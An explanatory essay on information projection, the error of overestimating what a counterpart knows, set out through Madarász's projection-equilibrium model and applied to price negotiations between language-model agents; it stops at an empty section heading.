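# Projection of private knowledge in negotiations between language model agents

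## What it means to project private knowledge onto a counterpart

Information projection is the error of overestimating how likely others are to know what one knows. Psychologists and economists first described it in people. It matters in negotiation because much of a bargainer's advantage comes from what the other side does not know. Language model agents now negotiate prices and contracts too, and they may or may not make the same error.

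*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes a simple sale of a kilogram of rice between two language model agents. The seller can get $1.00 for the rice on the open market, so it should refuse anything less. The buyer can get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00, so it should refuse to pay more. Any price in between leaves both better off.

To extend their example, suppose the seller knows the buyer's ceiling, the buyer does not know the seller's floor, and the seller makes one final offer. A buyer who doesn't know the floor would accept $1.80, since it is still below the market price. A buyer who knew the floor would see that $1.80 gives the seller most of the gain and, as people often do with lopsided offers, might reject any price above $1.50, which splits the gain evenly. A seller with correct beliefs therefore asks $1.80 and earns 80 cents, while one that wrongly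 thinks the buyer knows the floor asks $1.50 and earns 50 cents.

This can happen even if the seller is not certain that the buyer knows. If the seller puts the chance that the buyer knows at p, asking $1.80 earns it (1 − p) × $0.80 on average, against a sure $0.50 at the lower price. It therefore drops its price once p passes 0.375, and the buyer pays 30 cents less without having learned anything.

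### The agents and what each of them can see

A negotiating agent is a language model with a private prompt, a transcript shared with the other side, and a goal its user set. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the private prompt gives the agent's role, the item, a short persona, the agent's own price limit, and what each side knows about the other's limit. Each round, the model writes one to three sentences of strategy, which the other agent never sees, followed by a public message and an offer. One buyer of a loaf of bread wrote privately that it would open low to anchor the price, then talked publicly about how cheap the bread was at the superstore.

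The agents in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) are explicitly told to keep their limits confidential, and they must estimate the opponent's limit before each message. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses information cards, so one agent may see both sides' values while its counterpart reads only that the other value is hidden. The prompt also states that the agent's own value gives no additional information about the other agent's. In all these designs the experimenter fixes who knows what, so an agent's assumption about what its counterpart knows is either right or wrong.

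The model reads the private prompt and the shared transcript as one text in its context window, and only the wording shows which lines the counterpart has also read. Information can also be private without anyone planning it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that whatever an agent reads in its own context window is private to it unless it passes that information on. They discuss a supervising agent and its subordinates, but the same applies to two negotiators with separate context windows.

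People already use agents of this kind for real transactions. According to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), AI companies are rolling out agents that shop for consumers, though Amazon and some other retailers block them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace for 69 of the company's employees, shows the set-up most clearly. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each employee about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into a custom prompt for each person's agent, and the agents traded without human intervention. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

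*Private information* is something one party knows and the other does not, such as the seller's $1.00 floor. That floor is the seller's *reservation price*, the worst price at which a party would still trade. The buyer's is $2.00. The *surplus* is the total gain that a deal creates, here $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives the buyer's share of the surplus as (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's as (p − s)/(b − s), where b is the buyer's reservation price, s is the seller's and p is the price. The seller gets 80% of the surplus at a price of $1.80 and half at $1.50.

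The *Pareto frontier* is the set of deals in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the rice sale, every price from $1.00 to $2.00 lies on it, because any price change that helps one agent hurts the other. When a negotiation covers several issues, the two sides can agree on a deal that is off the frontier. If an employer and a recruit both prefer a start date in May but settle on June, their deal is off the frontier because a May start would be better for both.

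In a *self-play* experiment, the same model plays both sides. The two copies share everything they learned in training but not their private prompts, so each still has information the other lacks. But if the model projects, both sides project, and the experiment cannot show what an opponent that doesn't project would gain.

### Five errors that are easy to confuse

The seller that asks $1.50 because it thinks the buyer knows its floor commits *information projection*. The economist Kristóf Madarász formally defined this error. In *Projection Equilibrium*, Madarász (2013) writes that a person who projects exaggerates how much others share her private information and acts as if they could base their choices on it.

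*Ignorance projection* is the opposite error, overestimating the chance that others lack the information one lacks oneself. Madarász's example is a buyer who bids for an item whose quality only the seller knows. Suppose the item's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A buyer who thinks the seller doesn't know the value either will expect a bid of 50, the average, to secure any item. But the seller does know, and accepts only when the value is below 50, so the items the buyer gets are worth 25 to the seller on average. Madarász thinks there is much less direct evidence for ignorance projection than for information projection, and expects its effect to be weaker.

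*Preference projection* is a mistake about what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model the transcript of a finished negotiation and a private table of points showing how much each issue was worth to the model, then asked what one of the negotiators cared about most. With identical transcripts, the model answered correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's priorities and 51.6% when the table inverted them. Li and colleagues call this egocentric projection, a name that could cause confusion with information projection. A model can attribute its own priorities to someone else without assuming that person can see its table, so the result is good evidence of preference projection but no direct evidence of information projection.

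The *illusion of transparency* means overestimating how well others can read one's thoughts, aims or limits. A seller is under this illusion if it writes "I can't go much lower" and concludes that the buyer has now worked out the $1.00 floor. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The illusion of transparency in negotiations*, found that people trying to conceal their preferences overestimated how much they had revealed. Experienced negotiators trying to communicate some of their preferences also overestimated how much their partners had understood.

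How far the illusion of transparency differs from information projection is debatable. Van Boven and colleagues concluded from a third study that projection of one's own knowledge could not by itself explain their findings. Madarász counts the illusion among the evidence for information projection, and he used the phrase "illusion of transparency" in the title of a later paper on information projection. There is still a useful distinction, because people under the illusion of transparency believe their own words or manner have given the secret away. Information projection does not require this belief, so an agent could commit it before either side has sent a message.

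The last case is *disclosure*, where an agent tells the other side what it privately knows. In Anthropic's marketplace, an agent looking for a bicycle announced in its opening post, before any seller had named a price, that it had up to $100 for the right one. Every participant had a budget of $100, so the new information was the agent's willingness to spend all of it on a bicycle. The agent paid $65 for a folding bike whose seller had first suggested about $75.

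### Why belief and conduct need separate evidence

Information projection is a mistaken belief about what the counterpart knows, whereas disclosure is an act, and either can occur without the other. The seller that asks $1.50 for its rice projects its knowledge of the floor onto the buyer but never mentions the floor. A seller that says "my floor is $1.00" may understand that the buyer did not know. Disclosure is not an error if the user is happy for the agent to be frank. Projection can lead to disclosure, since an agent that thinks its secret is already out has little reason to guard it. But an order to keep the price limit confidential only prohibits disclosure, so the seller can obey it and still make the timid offer.

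Anyone who has the transcript and the private prompt can check for disclosure by comparing them. Projection is a belief, so it has to be inferred, and offers are a poor guide to it. In one trial that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, the small open model Qwen3-8B, playing the buyer of a bag of salt, opened with a bid of $6.17, exactly its ceiling. A buyer might do this because it believed the seller already knew the ceiling, or because it had no idea how to haggle. In another trial, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 insisted that it could not go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its floor was $1.32. This bluff is hard to reconcile with a belief that the buyer knew the floor, so it is evidence against projection in that trial.

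A better test holds the seller's information fixed and varies what the buyer knows. A seller that tracks this difference should bargain differently in the two cases. Some prompts make the test stricter by stating what the buyer doesn't know. When only the seller knows both limits, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tell it that the buyer does not know the seller's exact reservation price, so a seller that acts as if the buyer knows it goes against information in its instructions.

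The word "believes" is shorthand when applied to a model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take such words as metaphors, and nothing here requires a literal reading. An agent "believes" that the buyer knows the floor if the agent's answers and offers fit that assumption better than the assumption that the buyer doesn't know it.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea grew out of research on hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who knew an event's outcome could not put that knowledge aside when they judged how likely it had seemed beforehand. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's register of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

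Hindsight concerns one's own earlier, less informed self. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber extended the problem to other people in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). Economic theory had assumed that a better-informed party can reproduce the judgments of a less-informed one, and so can exploit the gap between them. Camerer and his colleagues tested this in experiments and found that people systematically fail to set aside what they know when they judge what a less-informed person believes or will do. They called this failure the *curse of knowledge*. Their paper brought the term into use, although according to The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge* they credited the psychologist Robin Hogarth with coining it.

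The curse of knowledge is closely related to information projection but differs from it. Suppose a seller has a floor of $1.25 and knows that the buyer has been told only that the floor lies between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer's best guess is the midpoint, $1.65. A cursed seller accepts that the buyer has not seen the floor but still predicts a guess too close to $1.25. A seller that projects information overestimates the probability that the buyer has seen the floor. Madarász based his theory of strategic behaviour, projection equilibrium, on information projection.

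### Three practical questions

The error can move value from one party to the other or destroy it. In the rice sale it only moves value, because a deal at $1.50 creates the same dollar of surplus as a deal at $1.80. Value can be lost when agents leave useful information unsaid. Suppose a supplier's agent could deliver a week early at no cost and assumes that the buyer's agent knows this. When the buyer's agent doesn't ask for early delivery, the supplier's agent concludes that the buyer has no use for it, and they sign a contract that both could have improved.

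Projection can also cause disputes. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's floor might offer 90 cents for the rice. A seller that thinks the buyer knows the floor will see the offer as bad faith, and may break off a sale that would have suited both. In *Negotiation under the curse of knowledge*, Pierrot (2019) studied people playing the ultimatum game and concluded that the curse can lead to more impasses. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Madarász derives a related effect that he calls false antagonism, in which people who overestimate how well others know their preferences attribute the others' hesitation to opposed interests when it actually comes from uncertainty.

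The other side may be able to profit from this projection. *Bargaining under the Illusion of Transparency* (Madarász, 2021) analyses a buyer who exaggerates the chance that her private information will leak to the seller, and shows that the seller earns more by letting her name a price first than by posting his own. Language model agents might exploit projection more crudely. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's cost could write "we both know what this rice costs you", and if the seller is already inclined to believe it, the buyer could gain 30 cents.

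## The formal model of projection

The rice seller that drops its price to $1.50 makes one decision based on one mistaken belief. In a longer negotiation, the mistake also affects later decisions, because the buyer reacts to the seller and the seller reacts to what it expects the buyer to do. To predict the outcome, a theory has to specify what each side knows, what each thinks the other knows, and whether either anticipates the other's mistake. Madarász's projection equilibrium does this by changing one part of the standard theory of games with private information, so this section starts with the standard theory.

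### States, information and equilibrium

Suppose the seller's floor is either $1.00 or $1.40 and the buyer's ceiling is either $1.60 or $2.00. Game theorists call each of the four possible combinations a *state*. At the start, all four are equally likely, and both sides know this.

Each side then learns only its own limit. A seller with a $1.00 floor knows that the state is either ($1.00, $1.60) or ($1.00, $2.00). A buyer with a $2.00 ceiling knows that it is either ($1.00, $2.00) or ($1.40, $2.00). Only ($1.00, $2.00) is consistent with both limits, so the two sides would know the state if they pooled their knowledge. Madarász calls this pooled knowledge their *joint information*. He writes P_i(ω) for the set of states that player i can't rule out when the true state is ω, and the joint information is the overlap, P⁺(ω) = P_i(ω) ∩ P_j(ω).

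A *strategy* is a plan that covers everything a player might have learned. For example, the seller could plan to ask $1.60 if its floor is $1.00 and $2.00 if its floor is $1.40. The seller cannot plan to ask for exactly the buyer's ceiling, because it doesn't know the ceiling, so that is not a strategy.

In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best available given its own information and the other side's actual strategy. Suppose the seller names one price, the buyer accepts or rejects it, and both care only about their own gain. The buyer does best by accepting any price up to its ceiling. A seller with a $1.00 floor that asks $2.00 sells half the time and earns 50 cents on average. If it asks $1.60, it always sells and earns 60 cents, so it asks $1.60. A seller with a $1.40 floor asks $2.00, because that earns 30 cents on average and asking $1.60 earns only 20. The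 seller's strategy in the previous paragraph is therefore its half of the equilibrium.

This is a demanding standard. Neither side knows the other's limit, but each knows what the other would do at every possible limit and exactly how much the other knows. Madarász drops this last assumption.

### The imaginary opponent

Madarász first modeled the error, in *Information Projection* (2012), for people who only have to judge others. If the true chance that someone else has a piece of information is p, a person who has it herself takes the chance to be (1 − ρ)p + ρ, where ρ, the *degree of projection*, runs from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0 she estimates the chance correctly, and at ρ = 1 she is certain that everyone knows what she knows.

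The seller in the original rice sale should ask $1.80 unless it assigns a probability above 0.375 to the buyer knowing its floor. Suppose the true probability that the floor has leaked is 0.2. An unbiased seller asks $1.80. A seller with ρ = 0.3 estimates the probability as 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44, so it asks $1.50.

In a game a player also has to predict what an opponent who had her information would do with it. Madarász handles this by splitting the opponent in two. The real opponent can act only on what he actually knows. The imaginary opponent can act on the joint information, so he knows her secrets as well as his own, and he exists only in her mind. She gives the imaginary opponent weight ρ and the real one weight 1 − ρ, and picks the strategy s that maximises

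(1 − ρ) × U(s, real opponent's strategy) + ρ × U(s, imaginary opponent's strategy),

where U is her expected payoff. At ρ = 0 the imaginary opponent drops out and this is the ordinary best-response condition. If both sides have the same information to begin with, the imaginary opponent knows nothing extra and the ordinary equilibrium survives.

For projection to change the seller's price, knowing the seller's floor must also change which prices the buyer would accept. The buyer that accepts any price up to its ceiling would do the same if it knew the floor, so a seller that projected would still ask $1.60 or $2.00. The floor mattered in the original rice sale because that buyer cared how the gain was split.

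The formula still doesn't specify what she expects the real opponent to do, or which of her strategies the imaginary opponent is responding to. Madarász specifies these in two ways, which he calls private and public projection.

### Private projection and the hide-and-seek game

Under private projection, both players start from the same ordinary equilibrium. Each then believes with probability ρ that her own information has leaked, and assumes that her opponent doesn't know she believes this. She therefore expects the real opponent to play his equilibrium strategy, and the imaginary one, who knows both players' information, to play the best reply to *her* equilibrium strategy. Neither player expects the other to project. This makes the private version easy to use, because once the ordinary equilibrium is known, one can work out each player's biased reply separately, without knowing the opponent's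 ρ.

Madarász's main illustration is a game of hide and seek. An attacker chooses place A or place B, and a defender chooses which of them to guard. With probability ½ the defender is weak at A, and then an attack there succeeds with probability w even if she is guarding it. She knows whether she is weak, and he doesn't. Her chances of winning are:

| | He attacks A | He attacks B |
|---|---|---|
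| She guards A | 1 if strong, 1 − w if weak | 0 |
| She guards B | 0 | 1 |

Madarász has the Normandy landings of June 1944 in mind. The Allies could land in Normandy or at Calais, which looked like easier terrain, and the Germans had some private information about whether Calais really was easier. The Germans expected the attack at Calais and defended it.

An unbiased defender guards B when she is weak and A when she is strong, so she never has to rely on her weak spot. Her choice looks like a coin toss to the attacker, so he may as well toss a coin himself, and she wins half the time however large w is.

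Now let ρ = 1. The defender is sure that the attacker has seen whether she is weak, and that he expects her to stick to the equilibrium plan. If she is weak, she reasons, he expects her at B and will attack A, so she guards A. If she is strong, he expects her at A and will attack B, so she guards B. She has turned a good plan upside down to outwit someone who knows nothing, since the real attacker is still tossing his coin. When strong she wins half the time as before. When weak she wins only (1 − w)/2 of the time, so on average she wins

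½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − w)/2 = ½ − w/4.

With w = 0.4 that is 40%. If neither side could tell whether she was weak, she would guard A five times in nine and win 44.4% of the time. Her private information therefore raises her win rate to 50% if she is unbiased, but lowers it to 40% if she projects fully. A negotiating agent with the same bias could, in principle, do better if its user told it less.

Madarász states that any ρ above zero makes the weak defender guard A, whatever the odds that she is weak. This holds when she is more likely to be weak than strong, because the attacker then favours A just enough to leave her indifferent between the two places, and the slightest suspicion of a leak makes her guard A. The claim isn't quite right when the odds are even and the attacker chooses by coin toss. The weak defender then guards A only once ρ exceeds w/(2 − w), which is 0.25 when w = 0.4. Below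 that threshold, she guards B whether weak or strong and still wins half the time. Above it, she plays the same way at ρ = 0.3 as at ρ = 0.9, so someone watching her play could conclude only that ρ was above 0.25.

### Public projection, where players partly see it coming

Under public projection, players know how their real opponents behave, including their mistakes. When predicting the attacker's behavior, the defender puts weight 1 − ρ on his real strategy and weight ρ on that of an imaginary attacker who has the joint information, knows her real strategy, and plays the best reply to it. Each player's strategy now depends on the other's, so the analyst has to solve for both at once. Madarász proves that a solution always exists in a game like this.

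The public version has an odd implication for what people believe about each other's beliefs, which Madarász explains with two card players, Judith and Paul. If both have ρ = 0.3, Paul's projection leads him to put a probability of 0.3 on Judith having seen his cards, though she hasn't. The odd implication concerns Judith's estimate of that probability.

She gives weight 0.7 to the real Paul, who puts the probability that she has seen his cards at 0.3, and weight 0.3 to an imaginary Paul, who has her information and so puts it at zero because he knows she hasn't seen them. Her overall estimate of Paul's probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.21, while the true figure is 0.3.

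In general, Judith thinks Paul gives probability (1 − ρ)ρ to her being fully informed, when the true figure is ρ. She notices his bias but underestimates it by ρ², and the more she projects, the more of it she misses. At ρ = 0.9, her estimate is only 0.09. If the two players project to different degrees, her estimate is (1 − her ρ) × his ρ, so she estimates his bias correctly if she is unbiased and thinks he isn't projecting onto her at all if she is fully biased.

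This makes the public version unusually easy to refute, because one number has to account for two different mistakes. In *The Biases of Others*, Madarász, Danz and Wang (2018) measured both mistakes in people and found that the link between ρ and ρ² was very close to the prediction.

It also means that the side without a secret can be biased in a way that matters. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's floor may assume the seller can easily tell this. The buyer will then underestimate how worried the seller is about a leak, and might mistake a timid price for generosity.

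Madarász leaves it to experiments to determine which version applies in which settings, but suggests that public projection suits those where players get more feedback. Under public projection, a player always gives some weight to what her opponent really does, so her beliefs can survive experience, whereas under private projection she may see him do something she thought impossible. Two agents that meet once and remember nothing get very little feedback, so the private version might suit them better, unless their training has already taught them how other bargainers behave.

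### Why changing who knows what is not enough

Suppose we model a player who projects as playing an ordinary game in which her secret really is public. In hide and seek, this model predicts her own behaviour correctly but her opponent's incorrectly.

In this example, w is again 0.4, the attacker is unbiased, and the defender's ρ is at least 1/(2 − w), or 0.625. In the equilibrium Madarász describes, the defender guards A 62.5% of the time when weak and half the time when strong. She would use the same frequencies against an attacker who could see whether she was weak, and that attacker would choose A at the same rates. The real attacker, who cannot see this, always chooses B, and she wins 43.75% of the time overall.

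She doesn't simply guard B, because she thinks she is most likely facing the imaginary attacker, who attacks A often enough to keep her unsure which one to guard. The real attacker can follow a completely predictable plan because he knows that she mispredicts it.

That plan could not be part of an ordinary equilibrium, however the information was distributed, because in an ordinary equilibrium the defender knows the attacker's strategy. If he attacked B in every state, she would guard B in every state, and he would then do better to attack A. The result depends on the attacker's belief that the defender is wrong about him.

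If experimenters show the buyer the seller's floor and run the negotiation again, they will learn how the agents bargain when both sides know the floor, but not how an uninformed buyer would treat a seller that wrongly believes the buyer knows it.

### Adding ignorance projection

So far the imaginary opponent has known at least as much as the real one, because the joint information includes everything the real one knows. To add ignorance projection, Madarász replaces the joint information, P⁺, with the player's own, P_i, so the imaginary opponent acts on exactly what the player knows. The rest of the definition stays the same. Strictly, he calls this combined version "projection equilibrium" and the version without ignorance projection "information projection equilibrium", but the shorter name can refer to both when the difference doesn't matter.

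The combined version makes sense when only the seller knows an item's quality, and Madarász reports that it fits data from such trades better than the ordinary equilibrium. It makes less sense when both sides have hidden price limits, because the rice seller would then imagine a buyer who knows the seller's floor but not the buyer's own ceiling.

Giving both errors the same ρ is also somewhat at odds with Madarász's expectation that ignorance projection is the weaker of the two. The joint-information version looks like the better starting point for price bargaining.

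### Where ρ comes from and whether it is stable

The model does not explain why ρ would be 0.3 rather than 0.8. In the 2012 paper, Madarász let ρ vary from one piece of information to another and acknowledged that the model does not predict which pieces people project more. So even a good estimate of ρ for price limits might be useless for delivery dates.

*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* attributes the human bias to people misreading how easily they process a piece of information, though the ability to suppress one's own knowledge may also play a part. In its two experiments, children learned the answers to factual questions and then estimated how many of their peers would know them. They overestimated only when the answers were familiar. If ease of processing causes the bias, people should project an arbitrary price limit they have just been given less than something they have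 known for years. An agent's price limit is usually arbitrary and newly given, but it's unclear whether a language model has anything that corresponds to ease of processing.

The most encouraging evidence that the degree of projection is stable concerns a different error, "type projection", which is the belief that rival bidders value the item as one does oneself. If a bidder who would pay $300,000 for a house projects her type, she thinks her rivals would pay $300,000 too, whereas if she projects information, she thinks they know what *she* would pay. Breitmoser (2016), in *Knowing me, imagining you*, reanalysed seven auction experiments and found a degree of type projection of around 0.5 throughout, even as bidders gained experience. Type projection is much closer to preference projection, so the 0.5 can't simply be applied to information projection. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) ask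 whether even type projection is general, since other experiments have found people neglecting information that was available to them.

Breitmoser also doubts that information projection is the right model for auctions, where bidders have different values but nobody is obviously missing a fact. He finds it more appealing when one side knows something the other doesn't. By that standard, it should suit negotiations where only the seller has a secret minimum price better than those where both sides have secret limits.

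### Whether a language model can hold such a belief

Because ρ is a weight inside a belief, estimating it for a language model requires assuming that the model has beliefs, at least in the thin sense that attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior. Researchers have started to test this assumption.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, what they would do about it. They counted the stated probability as a real belief only if someone who knew it couldn't predict the diagnosis any better by also looking at the model's decision, and if the decisions shifted consistently as the probability rose. Across four medical settings, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small for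 the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a model's belief from its answers to many questions rather than from any single answer. They asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 cases and checked whether one hidden number per case could predict the answers. They did this for kidney disease screening, forecasts of social science experiments, and games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. For highly capable models, the hidden number predicted held-out answers well, typically ranking 80% to 95% of cases correctly. Less capable models did much worse.

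This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for the best models, but it doesn't show that they have beliefs of the kind ρ describes. In Werewolf, the models had to judge whether another player was the werewolf, not what that player knew.

The same methods should work for projection, though, because whether the buyer knows the seller's floor is also a yes-or-no unknown. An experimenter could ask the rice seller in one conversation how likely the buyer is to know its floor, and in another have it choose between asking $1.80 and $1.50. If the seller gave 10% in the first and chose $1.50 in the second, it would be hard to describe as projecting. Either it wasn't acting on the 10%, or something else, such as caution or bad arithmetic, had set the price.

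It is also unclear whether such a test would measure the ρ of a model or only of a single run. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, split the run into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs they got from each. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so they argue that it will sometimes be useful to attribute a belief to a particular run instead of the underlying model. If that holds for projection, two copies of the same model in self-play could have different values of ρ, and a single agent's ρ could change between offers.

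## What the model predicts for bargaining, joint projects and advice

How much a player loses from a given ρ depends on how she thinks an informed opponent would use her private information. Madarász worked this out for a buyer bargaining over a price, two parties deciding whether to start a joint project, and an investor taking advice from an adviser with a stake in the answer.

### Haggling and the fear of a leak

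In the standard theory, a seller who can lower his price later is in a weak position. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller. Three buyers in four value it at $0.80 and the rest at $0.40, and he can't tell which kind he is facing. If he could commit to one price, he would ask $0.80 and earn $0.60 on average. But after a refusal, he would rather sell at $0.40 than not sell at all, and the buyer knows this.

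This hurts the seller more when the buyer has a shorter wait until the next round. If a gain in the next round is worth 90% of the same gain now, a high-value buyer who expects a price of $0.40 next round values waiting at 0.9 × ($0.80 − $0.40) = $0.36. She therefore pays at most $0.44 now, and the seller earns $0.42 on average instead of $0.60. If the rounds are shorter and a gain keeps 99% of its value, she pays at most $0.404 and he earns $0.402 on average.

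The economist Ronald Coase suggested in 1972 that this happens generally, an idea now called the *Coase conjecture*. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) gives the modern version. If the lowest possible buyer valuation is above zero, then as offers become arbitrarily frequent, trade happens almost at once and the seller's profit falls to that valuation. If the lowest valuation is zero, *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that the seller can sometimes keep his price high, because any cut would lead to the Coasian outcome and he would lose his profit.

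Projection can also make a high-value buyer buy too early. If the price is fixed at $0.60 now and $0.40 next round, an unbiased buyer gains $0.20 by buying now and $0.36 by waiting, so she waits. A buyer who projects thinks that with probability ρ the seller will know her value by the next round, ask the full $0.80 and leave her with nothing. Waiting is then worth only (1 − ρ) × $0.36 to her, so she buys now if ρ is above 4/9, even though the seller has learned nothing and made no threat.

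A seller who understands this can charge more. If he will ask $0.40 next round, a high-value buyer accepts any first price up to $0.80 − (1 − ρ) × $0.36. Once ρ passes 2/3, he earns more on average this way than the $0.60 from a posted price, because he charges the high-value buyer a high price and still sells to the low-value buyer a round later. Madarász describes such results as a partial reversal of the Coasian ones, because a seller can benefit from being less committed to his price.

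Faster offers hurt the seller in Coase's model, but here they can help him. A buyer who imagines a new chance of a leak in every round discounts the future for both delay and exposure, while the seller discounts it only for delay. When rounds are shorter, delay matters very little to either of them, but the buyer may still fear a leak in each round. Suppose the price will reach $0.40 only after 20 very short rounds, and she believes each round carries a 10% chance of a leak. She thinks her secret has a 12% chance of lasting that long, so she would pay about $0.75 now.

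Madarász finds that, in the limit as offers speed up, bargaining turns into fast haggling in which the seller takes the whole surplus, provided that the imagined leaks don't become rare too quickly relative to the offers. A buyer who imagines leaks per hour rather than per message might not meet that condition. In a 2015 working-paper version, Madarász found a stronger result for a narrower case, with a full reversal at any positive ρ if the players use stationary strategies, which roughly means that they don't base their behavior on the earlier history of the talks.

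Madarász finds that when both sides agree there is a real risk of the seller learning the buyer's value, bargaining is slow and becomes equivalent to simply waiting. A seller who expects to learn the value has a reason to wait. If the buyer only imagines this risk, the seller knows that there is nothing to wait for.

The same fear explains why a seller can earn more by letting the buyer name a price than by posting one. Suppose the buyer makes an offer, and the seller can either accept it or name one final price a round later. If he knew she valued the item at $0.80, he would reject any offer below $0.72, because that is what asking $0.80 a round later is worth to him. If he thought she valued it at $0.40, he would accept as little as $0.36.

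A high-value buyer could therefore pose as a low-value one and offer $0.36. She gains $0.44 if this works and nothing if her value has leaked. Offering $0.72 gains her $0.08 either way, and she prefers this safe offer when ρ is above 9/11. Both kinds of buyer then offer 90% of their value, and the seller earns $0.63 on average, three cents more than with the posted price. Madarász states the general result without a threshold, so the threshold is probably this high only because the example has just two values and one counter-offer.

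These results depend heavily on the buyer expecting an informed seller to be ruthless. In the example with fixed prices, if she thinks a seller who knew her value would ask $0.60 again next round instead of $0.80, she buys at once only if ρ is above 8/9. If she thinks he would ask $0.50, she waits even when she is certain of a leak. A buyer who expects an informed seller to split the surplus evenly expects to pay $0.40 either way, so projection doesn't change her decision.

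The illusion of transparency that Van Boven and colleagues found in negotiators supports only half of the model's account. Separate evidence is needed on what a negotiator expects a better-informed opponent to do, whether the negotiator is a person or a language model agent.

### Joint projects and false antagonism

Projection makes the haggling buyer too eager to close a deal. In a joint project, it can stop both parties from proposing one.

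Suppose two firms could develop a product together. Each privately knows the project's value to it, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Each firm decides whether to propose the project without seeing the other's choice. If one proposes it and the other also values it, the other joins and each gets its own value. If the other doesn't want the project, the firm that proposed it loses c, perhaps the cost of preparing the proposal. Madarász applies the same game to trading partners, dissenters inside an organization and two strangers in a bar.

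An interested firm that moves gets the project whenever the other firm is also interested. If it waits, it avoids the risk of losing c but gets the project only if the other firm moves, so waiting is more attractive when the other firm is more likely to move. A firm that projects its private knowledge thinks the other may already know it is interested. It expects that an interested partner who knew this would not fear losing c and would move, so it waits. The other firm reasons the same way, so both wait to avoid the risk of losing c, and neither gets the project.

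The size of the effect follows from comparing the two options. Let v be the project's value to an interested firm, and let k be the cutoff above which firms actually move. The firm expects

- ½(v − c) if it moves, since the other firm is interested half the time;
- ½v × [1 − (1 − ρ)k] if it waits, since it thinks an interested partner will fail to move only if he is uninformed and his value is below k.

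A firm whose value is exactly k is indifferent between moving and not moving, which gives k = √(c/(1 − ρ)), the cutoff in Madarász's paper. With c = 0.16, an unbiased firm moves if the project is worth more than 0.4 to it. At ρ = 0.75, the project has to be worth more than 0.8. When both firms want the project, it goes ahead 84% of the time without bias and 36% at ρ = 0.75. When ρ is 0.84 or higher, neither firm moves, so the project never goes ahead.

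Each firm then misinterprets the other's silence. It knows it held back because it feared rejection, but it thinks the other firm had less to fear. At ρ = 0.75, a firm that did not move is interested 44% of the time, but an interested partner puts the chance at 17%. Averaged over all the moves and silences it might see, an interested firm's estimate of the chance that the other is interested falls from 50% to 25%. If firms interpreted each other correctly, the average would stay at 50%.

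An uninterested firm makes the opposite mistake. It assumes the other firm stayed silent because that firm knew a proposal would fail, so it reads too little into the silence, and its estimate rises on average from 50% to 54%. Each side comes to think the other wants the opposite of what it wants, which is the *false antagonism* mentioned earlier.

Madarász cites a 2005 study by Nicole Shelton and Jennifer Richeson as evidence that people misread each other in this way. White and Black students at two American universities wanted more friends of the other race. They attributed their own reserve to fear of rejection and the other group's to lack of interest. This fits the mechanism well but doesn't establish that information projection was the cause, since people might just think they are unusually shy.

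Repetition can make matters much worse. Suppose the firms face the same decision repeatedly while c falls, perhaps because courts become better at enforcing contracts. If both are unbiased and want the project, they eventually start it with probability 1 − c, where c is the final cost, so nearly all willing partners start when that cost is low. But Madarász shows that for any positive ρ, the cost can fall along a path on which almost no willing partners ever start, however low it ends up. By the time the cost is low, each firm is nearly certain that the other isn't interested.

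Suppose ρ = 0.3 and the cost starts at 0.7, just high enough to keep every firm from moving. The silence is therefore uninformative, but an interested firm thinks there was a 30% chance that an interested partner would have known of its interest and moved. It therefore multiplies the odds that the other is interested by 0.7. In the next round, even the keenest firm would move only if the cost were 30% lower, and the cost would have to be a further 30% lower in each later round.

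If the cost falls by only 25% each time, it falls too slowly for the biased firms ever to move. After 20 such falls the cost is about 0.002, and two willing unbiased firms would have found each other with a probability of 99.8%. By then, each biased firm puts the chance that the other is interested at less than one in a thousand.

If the cost instead drops suddenly to zero, every interested firm moves, and each is surprised that the others do too. The outcome therefore depends on how the cost has changed as well as on its present level. Madarász suggests this could explain why people who grew up with unreliable courts still distrust trading partners after the courts improve.

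The calculation assumes that firms remember earlier rounds but plan only for the current one, and that they imagine a new leak each round. Agents with no memory between negotiations can't build up mistrust from one deal to the next, though they could during a long exchange of messages.

The prediction that both sides hold back also depends on the kind of project. In this game, investment by one firm is almost as good as investment by both. Projection has the opposite effect when investing pays much better if the other side invests too, as when two firms each have to build half of a production line. Each firm then overestimates the chance that the other will invest, which makes its own investment look safer, and Madarász finds that both invest more than unbiased firms would. Someone who took low investment as evidence of projection would therefore misread the agents' behavior in such a project.

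### Advice from an interested party

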